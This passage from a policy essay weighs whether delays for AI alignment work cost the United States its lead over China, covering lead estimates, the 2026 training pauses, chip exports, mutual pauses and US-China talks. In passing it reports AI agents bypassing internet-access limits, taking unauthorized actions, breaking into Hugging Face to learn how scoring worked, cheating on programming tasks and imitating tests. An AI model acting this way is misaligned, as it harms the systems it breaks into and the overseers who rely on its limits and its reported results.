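The shortest estimated gaps are for open models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that they were about four months behind closed ones. That gap is between open and closed models, not between countries, although many of the best open models are Chinese. In July the UK's AI Security Institute put China's leading open models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025, and quotes an executive who predicted that it would soon vanish.

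The American lead hadn't vanished by the end of the year. In November the writer Dan Wang, in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, put the leading American companies six to nine months ahead. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* says that China's best models score about as well across dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. ChinaTalk adds two months to the seven-month average in Epoch's data, because Epoch dates models by their public release and American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months first.

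| Source of the estimate | Date | What it measures | Lead in months | Share lost in a one-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Alexander | November 2025 | What a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth | 12 to 24 | 4 to 8% |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Closed models over open ones | 4 | 25% |
| David Sacks | June 2026 | America over China, with no method given | 6 to 9 | 11 to 17% |
| UK AI Security Institute | July 2026 | Closed models over Chinese open ones, on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 | 14 to 25% |
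| Dan Wang | November 2026 | Leading American companies over Chinese ones | 6 to 9 | 11 to 17% |
| Dario Amodei | November 2026 | American models over Chinese ones | 6 to 12 | 8 to 17% |
| 80,000 Hours | December 2026 | Scores on dozens of tests | 6.5 | 15% |
| ChinaTalk | December 2026 | Release dates, with two months added for unreleased models | 9 | 11% |

Stanford University's AI Index doesn't fit in the table because it measures the gap in scores rather than time. According to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*, Stanford reported in 2026 that the gap in performance had "effectively closed", because in March the best American model was only 2.7 per cent ahead. A rival might need a year to gain the last 2.7 per cent if progress is slow, or only a few weeks if it is fast.

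Alexander's estimate is the highest because he calculates it from computing power. The Institute for Progress uses the same method and gets about 13 months, which is within his range. Chinese companies have closed roughly half of that gap through distillation, which means training on the output of American models. I would therefore assume a lead of six to nine months for a country deciding how long it can delay now. Anthropic's six weeks would be 15 to 23 per cent of that lead.

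That would be the loss if all the American companies stopped together and China carried on. If only Anthropic stops, OpenAI and Google keep going, so the American lead shrinks by at most Anthropic's lead over the next American company. If Anthropic isn't in front, the American lead doesn't shrink at all. A short delay may therefore set Anthropic back considerably against OpenAI while barely affecting the United States' position.

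China might not carry on as before, either. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that what matters is how large the gap would be if America slowed down. On the estimate of a 13-month American lead, Chinese companies recover 6.5 months by following American ones, which leaves a gap of 6.5 months. If they always recover half of the lead, a one-month delay by every American company reduces the gap to 6 months. If they always recover 6.5 months, the same delay reduces it to 5.5.

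Even if a government knew exactly how much alignment work would shorten its lead, it still wouldn't know how much of that lead it could give up. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and the policies they favoured implied that a larger lead is always better. A government that thinks this way will refuse a six-week delay whether it is six months or six years ahead.

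Qian adds that people who fear a Chinese victory often count advantages that would make little difference during a slowdown. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but most of it goes to industry, and China is short of advanced chips. A slowdown of a few weeks wouldn't give China enough time to turn spare electricity into computing power.

### The pauses of 2026

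In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their most advanced work, so there is now some evidence about how much ground a company loses in practice when it delays.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training for two weeks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that Anthropic had insisted days earlier that its own safety measures were good enough for it to carry on. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold longer, until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*.

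Anthropic then disclosed that it too had paused, stopping the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July (Nolan, 2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet certain security standards before returning to its old work.

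In September OpenAI paused again after an agent bypassed the limits on its internet access. This time it stopped training and testing its most capable models with tools. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident in its new safeguards. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic's six-week delay followed in November.

These pauses don't seem to have let China catch up. Sacks put the lead at six to nine months in June, before any of the pauses, and Wang gave the same range in November. This is weak evidence, since neither man explains how he got his figure, the pauses were partial, and American companies were also making it harder for Chinese ones to copy them. But two weeks is only about 7 per cent of a seven-month lead, so there was little reason to expect a large change.

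Anthropic's delays of several weeks in the summer and at least six more in the winter add up to perhaps two and a half months in half a year. If every leading American company lost that much time every half-year, and China lost none, a seven-month lead would be gone in about a year and a half. The race argument is much stronger against repeated pauses by the whole industry than against any one of these pauses.

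OpenAI's August delay seems to have come more from too little earlier alignment work than from too much caution. Sam Altman said the company had always promised to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", and he told Heath that it was holding back its largest run while it studied "various degrees of misalignment". If its models had stayed within their instructions, OpenAI would have had less to study. The September pause had a similar cause, though better restrictions on internet access might have prevented it without any progress in alignment.

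Anthropic's summer pause is harder to classify. The incidents happened during tests in which Anthropic had deliberately removed its models' normal cyber safeguards, and Axios reports a fault in the setup of one outside test. Much of the work that followed was on security. Some of the lost weeks therefore resulted from careless testing, which alignment research would not have corrected.

The November delay was a precaution, and Amodei said no incident had prompted it. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, quotes him as wanting time to improve "the security guarding its model weights". The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model.

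Earlier alignment work might not have saved time overall. It takes time too, and some faults may appear only in a model capable enough to show them. If lost time is all that matters, it makes no sense to spend six weeks preventing a two-week pause. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that Anthropic had always devoted a substantial fraction of its efforts to AI's risks, but by September he had concluded that this wasn't enough and that companies also had to slow the growth of their models' capabilities. If he is right, the companies would have faced some delay however much alignment work they had done.

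Even so, every option OpenAI had in August involved some delay. It had already put speed first and still lost two weeks, at a time determined by its models' behaviour rather than by its own plans.

### Chip exports cost more

Selling chips to China threatens America's lead far more than losing a few days to safety rules. Alexander cites a projection by the Institute for Progress of how much computing power each country would add in 2026. America would add 31 times as much as China if chip smuggling stopped, 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and about twice as much if the government allowed companies to sell advanced chips to China directly.

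Under the same rule that a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, America would lose eight to seventeen months if its advantage fell from tenfold to twofold. That is about 80 times as much time as it would lose to the safety rules. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the immediate loss, because the projection covers only new chips and America would keep those it already has, but the difference is too large for this to matter much.

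Alexander complains that some people who say safety rules will make America lose the race also support selling chips abroad. He names Sacks, who opposed the Biden administration's controls on chip sales. Sacks has a partial defence, since he counts the race as won when the world runs on American technology, and selling chips abroad helps with that. But anyone who fears that China will build superintelligence first can't use this defence.

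Supporters of chip exports also argue that China will develop its own chips faster if it can't buy American ones. Alexander replies that China wants to be self-sufficient whatever America does, so it would use American chips and still develop its own. Others say that a shortage forces Chinese engineers to become more efficient. Alexander reports that these people lose enthusiasm for the theory when he asks whether America should adopt much stricter safety rules to make its own engineers more efficient.

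Safety rules still reduce a country's lead. A government that wanted the largest possible lead would restrict chips and also refuse to delay for alignment. But the comparison shows that a country can delay somewhat for alignment and still stay ahead if it is willing to protect its lead in other ways.

American policy has since moved in Alexander's direction. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) describes a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Chinese companies had been using advanced American chips without importing them by renting them in data centres outside China. Certain data centres now need permission to rent out large amounts of this computing power to companies headquartered in China. Some of those already doing so must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, and officials will decide case by case.

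The rule could set Chinese companies back by far more time than Anthropic has given up. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Moonshot, which made Kimi K3, usually leaves about six months between major releases. According to a person who knows its operations, Moonshot expects this gap to grow to twelve months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. That delay of at least six months would be over four times as long as Anthropic's. Moonshot's competitor Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model in November but may now have to wait until 2027, partly because American companies have become better at preventing distillation.

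These are predictions from unnamed sources, and Moonshot might still get permission to rent the chips or find others. It has also denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that he expects the effects to vary, because Z.AI and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use Chinese chips. He calls 2027 a critical year for finding out whether those systems can handle long training runs. Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could be as much as nine months behind.

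If the new rule works, America's lead will allow longer delays than it did in the summer. Anyone who thinks six weeks of alignment work would give up too much of that lead should at least use the latest estimate of it, not one from July.

### Could alignment help a country win?

So far I have assumed that alignment work slows a country down, but some people think a country would get ahead by doing more of it.

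Aschenbrenner argued in 2023 that a company might not be allowed to use an AGI it couldn't align. If so, a company that had solved alignment could release its system while its competitors waited. He expected the public to turn cautious as suddenly as it did over covid, when America went into lockdown a few weeks after most people had been paying little attention to the virus. He thought alignment would be extremely valuable even if this reaction was a serious barrier in only half of possible futures.

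Suppose a company has a 50 per cent chance of finishing a model and then having to hold it back for six months, which is an expected delay of three months. Six weeks of alignment work beforehand would save time on average if it cut the chance of a hold-up to below about 27 per cent. That is a large reduction for six weeks of work, but the work could be worthwhile even if it didn't save as much time as it took, because the model would also be safer.

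The pauses of 2026 partly support Aschenbrenner's view. Misbehaving models slowed OpenAI and kept GPT-6.1 Astra from being released as planned. But OpenAI paused voluntarily, without the public uproar he predicted, and could usually resume within weeks. Alignment has occasionally delayed companies, but it hasn't been their main constraint.

The Center for AI Policy, which has campaigned for compulsory outside tests of advanced models, makes the bolder claim that a misaligned AI is as useless as a nuclear missile that nobody can aim. It compares building one to building a missile that explodes on the launch pad. If a country asks such a system to hack into enemy servers, the system might hack into the country's own servers instead, because that is the easiest way to control its reward. OpenAI's agents did something somewhat similar when they broke into Hugging Face to learn how the scoring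 worked.

A model that isn't fully aligned can still be useful. METR found that o3 cheated on programming tasks, and people still used it to write programs. A model can nearly always do what its users want but fail badly in the remaining cases. An army might find such a model useful for years before it failed in a way that mattered, so a country could gain a military advantage from it.

The Center for AI Policy also says it wouldn't matter if China built misaligned transformative AI first, because such AI makes its builders less powerful. This can't be right if the AI is powerful enough to escape its builders, since the damage would spread beyond China. But the claim exposes a weakness in the race argument, which assumes that whoever builds the system will be able to use it.

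I doubt that, in general, more alignment work would speed up the whole AI industry. The argument that it would is that companies do so little of it today, and customers avoid AI they can't trust, so there is no real trade-off yet between speed and safety. But if more alignment work paid for itself, companies in fierce competition would already have a good reason to do it. They have less reason to do work whose benefits they must share. For example, when OpenAI prevents an accident that would have damaged trust in every chatbot, Google gains too.

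Better protection against theft could also save time. Alexander points out that a secure data centre keeps a hostile AI in and Chinese spies out. People worried about AI safety supported SB 53, a law that makes large developers report how they protect their models' weights. They also want chips that report their location, which would help enforce any future international agreement and make smuggling harder.

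Krishnan doubts this is worth much. He says the companies already protect their weights, which are worth billions of dollars, and that Chinese progress didn't seem to come from stealing them. He may be right about theft, but Chinese companies can also gain from American models by distilling them. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its models to distillation by Chinese developers. If distillation gains China 6.5 months, American companies could make up for a six-week delay by cutting that gain by about a fifth.

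Anthropic is using its delay partly to improve its security. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company has set up restricted computing clusters and fixed more than 18,000 security faults in its internal systems. But security saves time by stopping copiers, and a company could get that benefit without doing any alignment work. The benefit would also be limited if Chinese developers could copy a different American company.

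Alexander's last argument is that a little regulation now could prevent much more later. He expects governments to overreact after an accident, as they did with aviation after the attacks of 11 September 2001. If safety rules add 1 per cent to the cost of training and halve the chance of a catastrophe in the near future, he thinks they are probably worth it for the industry itself. Krishnan draws the opposite lesson from aviation after 2001. He thinks sensible rules create an apparatus that keeps growing, so a small law today could make a large one more likely.

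Both effects are plausible, and Krishnan's is a reason to be careful about new laws. It is a much weaker reason to avoid voluntary alignment work, which creates no new regulator. Accidents do attract regulators, and OpenAI's managers and engineers will have to spend time on the investigations into the break-in at Hugging Face.

No company has yet been ruined by being cautious. Amodei says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic still raised $81 billion on 19 November, in the largest stock market debut on record. Eleven days later, the company announced a six-week delay in training its latest model.

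## Would a rival keep racing if one side held back?

China would probably keep building AI if America slowed down alone, but it doesn't seem to be racing for superintelligence now. The race argument's fourth premise is that a rival state is racing to build AGI or probably will, and people who use the argument against a delay also assume that the rival wouldn't slow down in return. That assumption is much more likely to hold if America delays alone than if both countries agree to delay.

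### What China seems to want

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes a Chinese strategy that some observers call "fast follow". China is far behind in chip production and expects to need about ten years to catch up. Until then it accepts that American models will be better, and uses smuggled chips and stolen techniques to keep the gap to one or two years instead of four or five. It hopes to win by putting AI to use more widely. America's model might be cleverer but only answer questions in a data centre, while China's model would be guiding missiles, drones and tens of thousands of humanoid robots.

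Alexander infers that the Chinese don't really believe in superintelligence. If they did, an American lead of a year or two ought to terrify them, since robots and drones wouldn't be much use against a superintelligence. But China has to accept a lag while it is short of chips, so it may be patient only because it has no choice. Alexander says his account comes mostly from personal conversations, though he finds it close to the conclusions of two other writers, Nathan Barnard and Dean Ball.

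It would be more telling if China turned down chips it could buy. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that Chinese companies can buy under American licences. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reports "a paucity of orders" for it while China tries to build up its own chip industry, which he thinks is many years behind (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A country racing to build superintelligence would presumably buy every good chip on offer. But Chinese companies had been renting better chips in data centres abroad, so they may have badly wanted computing power without needing the H200. The low orders are consistent with a government that cares more about self-sufficiency than speed, but they don't prove it.

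In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues also judged that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", but they thought American policy could provoke it into doing so.

Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than this. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, says he believes in superintelligence, and Alexander names him as a notable exception to his account. Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence. If either company built one, the government's interest in factories would hardly matter. But both need far more chips than they can easily get, and the government strongly influences who gets them. A company's roadmap is therefore weaker evidence of a national race than a large state project would be.

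Rohit Krishnan makes the better objection in Strange Loop Canon, that Beijing can change course quickly. Chinese leaders might drop their "fast follow" strategy within weeks if American models began to improve themselves. They couldn't build chip factories in that time, but they could pool China's existing chips in a single project. A government that relies on China's present aims should therefore keep checking whether they have changed.

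Official statements don't establish whether China would keep racing if the United States held back. The State Council's 2017 plan aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030, an industrial goal that doesn't require superintelligence. In September 2026 Xi Jinping told Trump at the White House that the two countries compete in AI but have even more reasons to cooperate. According to Guangming Online's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026), he wanted them to use their strengths "rather than guarding against each other" and to keep AI under human control. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that in Shenzhen in November he asked for closer coordination against AI's security risks.

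Xi would have reason to say this even if he were racing, because the country that is behind gains when the country ahead relaxes. "Guarding against each other" could also be a complaint about American limits on chips. Still, his words are some evidence that China does not care only about speed, since he has twice raised the risk himself in front of the American president.

China could also race hard for military AI even if it doubts superintelligence. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says the People's Liberation Army wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before its enemies do. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes his warning that AI mistakes will repeatedly kill people until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider. This gives America a reason to watch Chinese weapons closely, but a chatbot company does little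 to counter them by skipping alignment work.

### Slowing down alone or together

Restraint can be unilateral, where one side slows down regardless of what its rival does, or mutual, where both slow down together. The race argument is strongest against a long unilateral pause. A country that stopped alone for a year could lose its lead and would still face the danger of a rival's system escaping control.

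Most people who want a pause agree that a rival would keep racing, so they ask for a mutual pause. Alexander quotes Pause AI, which he considers the most extreme organisation in this camp. On China, it says it is "primarily asking for an international pause, enforced by a treaty", which China would also have to sign. The objection that China wouldn't stop if America did doesn't apply to this proposal, because under the treaty America wouldn't stop alone. An opponent has to argue that China would refuse to sign, or would sign and cheat.

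Some proposals are less clear about whether rivals would pause too. In November 2026 Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Congress can bind OpenAI but not DeepSeek, so such a law would be unilateral until a treaty followed. Lifland's plan to pause first and negotiate during the pause would also begin unilaterally.

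How long America could negotiate in that way depends on its lead. The first two rounds of the AI dialogue between America and China were scheduled about ten weeks apart. At that pace, a lead of six to nine months leaves time for three or four more rounds, which is very little time to negotiate a treaty on a technology neither side fully understands. A country could instead announce a short delay and offer to extend it if the rival did the same. If the rival refused, the country would have lost only the weeks it had already decided to wait.

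### Does racing make the rival race?

Racing may create the competitor it is supposed to beat. If each government sees the other's progress as a threat, each has a reason to speed up when the other does. Rendall and colleagues therefore want America to avoid provoking China, and point out that America might lose the race it started.

The United States has given China some provocation. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. An American intelligence official had dismissed Sam Altman's claim about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" as a sales pitch, but a Chinese official could quote the commission as evidence that America was racing.

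The best evidence that China reacts to American pressure is that, according to Alexander, it sped up its own chip production after America cut off exports. Some people who want to sell chips to China argue similarly that independence in chips is now about fifth among China's priorities, and that too large an American lead would make it the top one. Alexander finds this far too clever, and adds that anyone who believes it can't also object to safety rules on the grounds that they shrink the lead. Yet he too expects China to respond to what America does. He says China is debating whether it can prioritize safety while competing with America, and that visible American caution might strengthen the people there who want more caution.

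All this makes it plausible that China would race harder if America did, but it doesn't follow that China would slow down if America did. A rival that races out of fear may slow down when the threat recedes, while one that wants to lead will use the chance to get ahead. Fear of falling behind motivated Japan in 1941 and Germany before 1914, but nobody can tell in advance how much of China's behaviour it explains.

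The American pauses of 2026 were a poor test of whether Chinese companies would also hold back. They lasted weeks, covered only part of the companies' work, and came with no request that Chinese companies do the same. The delays that people expected at Moonshot and Z.AI in November came from a shortage of computing power and obstacles to distillation, not from reciprocity. Chinese companies that learn from American models would slow down somewhat if there were fewer new models to learn from, but not by choice, and only until they had caught up.

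### Could anyone check?

The usual objection to a mutual pause is that the other side would cheat and nobody would know. AI is hard to count, as Rendall and colleagues say, but the chips that train it are physical objects. The location-reporting chips that Alexander wants to use to stop smugglers could also help governments monitor a pause.

America's record on stopping chip smuggling to China is discouraging. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency responsible, has about $50 million a year for this work, and Alexander reports that experts consider this too little. The Institute for Progress's projections for 2026 imply that smuggled chips would provide about two thirds of the computing power China adds that year. If America loses track of that many of its own chips, it would have even more trouble tracking the ones China makes.

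But smugglers can split up a shipment, whereas a company training a leading model has to bring a vast number of chips together and supply them with power. Katzke and Futerman think a national superintelligence project would be too large to hide. If they are right, a project that breached a treaty would be hard to hide too.

Research on better methods is much harder to see, because it happens in people's heads and on ordinary computers. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result every eight months. If that continued, the chips a treaty allowed would do the work of eight times as many after two years. The two governments would have to keep lowering the limit and agree each time on how much.

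How reliable the checks on a pause must be depends on what a country could gain by cheating. Suppose America is seven months ahead, both countries stop, and China secretly carries on. If America finds out after three months, it can start again with a lead of four months. If America cheats for three months instead, China ends up ten months behind. So the country that is behind needs reliable checks more, although it is mostly Americans who say that an agreement would be worthless without them. This reasoning fails in a fast takeoff, where three months could decide the outcome.

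The table compares the things that the two countries might promise.

| Promise | What the other side could check | What a cheat would gain |
|---|---|---|
| No very large training runs | Chips, data centres and power use | Progress until someone notices |
| No research on better algorithms | Very little | Progress, perhaps for years |
| A person approves major military operations | Almost nothing from outside | Faster decisions in a war |
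| Common tests before release | Whether outsiders get the same results | An earlier release |
| Warnings about serious incidents | Incidents that outsiders notice | Less embarrassment |

### The calls to pace the frontier

American companies have also discussed restraint among themselves. An open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026, and Dario Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that September. He proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for anyone else.

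ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Altman agreed with Amodei about the need to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg, however, implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together and mentioned that Meta had delayed a model of its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

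The companies found it easiest to promise what each could do alone. Letting evaluators in takes little time, and a company doesn't fall behind OpenAI or Google by doing it first. Agreeing on a common pace is harder, because one large company that doesn't join can take the others' customers. Meta's leadership may not be united on this. VOA reports that Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer, wrote in November that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. He wanted researchers to leave the "default path".

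Even if every American company joined, making the restraint mutual among them, America would still be holding back unilaterally. OpenAI would no longer have to fear Anthropic, which would remove much of the pressure to hurry, but someone who fears China would object just as strongly as before. Amodei's proposal therefore needs its international part if the delay is to be long.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

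The US and Chinese governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, as part of trade talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive. Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails at the time (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). Later that week, he and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House said that what it calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

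On 10 November Bessent said that he also expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (ChinaTechNews, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). This would bring the talks close to alignment work, since some of those tests show whether a model does what its developers intend. Secretary of State Marco Rubio was less encouraging the same day, saying that officials had talked at a technical level but had nothing to announce (Prokerala, *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*, 2026). A week later, public statements still didn't cover who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

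After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. VOA found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* adds that the Chinese foreign ministry spoke only of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control, and named no limits on military systems. Nobody has explained whether a commander would have to approve each strike or could approve a whole operation at once. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has said how anyone would monitor compliance.

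Xi and Joe Biden set a precedent in November 2024, when they agreed that people must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding is broader, if Bessent described it accurately, but neither would slow AI development. Bessent said that the new understanding had nothing to do with competition, and that American companies had to stay ahead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models.

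Back in Washington a day after rejecting "globalist regulation" in Shenzhen, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" because superintelligence might be "too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for him, but he didn't say what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. He may see a deal between two presidents as different from a global rule, or he may not have decided what he wants.

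UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the governments set the second round of the dialogue for 27 November. It isn't clear what, if anything, that meeting settled. Nothing the governments had announced beforehand would delay a training run. Three days before the meeting date, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri suggested the more useful subject of what developers must do before they release a system. Such requirements could be modest at first and still give each side something to check, and neither country would have to stop.

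The talks are therefore evidence that China will discuss AI risk, but not that it will slow down. They also show how far the two countries are from the treaty that most advocates of a pause want. A government that put off all alignment work until it had such a treaty could wait for years.

### Research that needs no treaty

Alignment research can go ahead without any agreement. If Anthropic learns how to stop a model from deceiving its users, its models are safer whatever DeepSeek does, and no one has to inspect Chinese data centres first. The research may shorten Anthropic's lead by a few weeks, but it would still be useful if a rival cheated, whereas a pause would lose much of its value.

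A country can also share the results with its rival. This sounds perverse in a race, but the earlier inequality shows when it makes sense. There, *q* was the country's chance of arriving first, *C* the cost of a loss of control, and *R* the cost of a victory in which the rival stays in control. If sharing lowers the rival's chance of losing control by an amount *v*, and changes nothing else, the country saves

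(1 − *q*)*v*(*C* − *R*).

Sharing helps whenever the country would rather lose to a rival that controls its AI than to one that doesn't. With *q* at 80 per cent, *R* at half of *C*, and *v* at 5 percentage points, the benefit is 0.005. But if the shared work also made the rival faster, reducing the country's chance of arriving first by two points, the loss would be 0.0075 and sharing would be a mistake. These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones, but they show that a country should be generous with research that makes a rival's AI safer and careful with research that makes it more capable.

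Sharing alignment work can be worthwhile even if AI never gives anyone a decisive advantage. OpenAI's agents broke into an American company, and a Chinese company's agents could do the same. Americans also use Chinese models, some of which anyone can download. They would benefit directly if those models were less prone to cheat or deceive.

But much alignment research also makes a model more useful. The automated researchers that Chen and colleagues tested found ways to reduce hallucination, and a Chinese company that adopted those methods would have a better product to sell. An army would also gain from a model that reliably followed its orders. Rendall and colleagues warn that states will want AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's, and that competition for power could end in catastrophe even if the systems are aligned. They add that apparent success with alignment could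 make governments complacent. A rival might trust a method that works on today's models to work on a much stronger one.

Tests carry different risks. To find out whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, testers need to know a lot about how to do it, and a detailed test could teach a rival the same things. The results could also reveal what American models can do in a cyberattack. A developer that has the exact questions can train its model to pass them, as some of Chen and colleagues' agents tried to do by imitating the tests in their training data.

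Similarly, if OpenAI published every detail of how it monitors its agents, other companies could copy the system, but attackers could also look for what it misses. An incident alert may have to describe a weakness that nobody has fixed yet. The two governments could exchange testing procedures, general accounts of what went wrong, and methods for finding deception, while keeping their model weights, most dangerous test questions, and unfixed security flaws secret.
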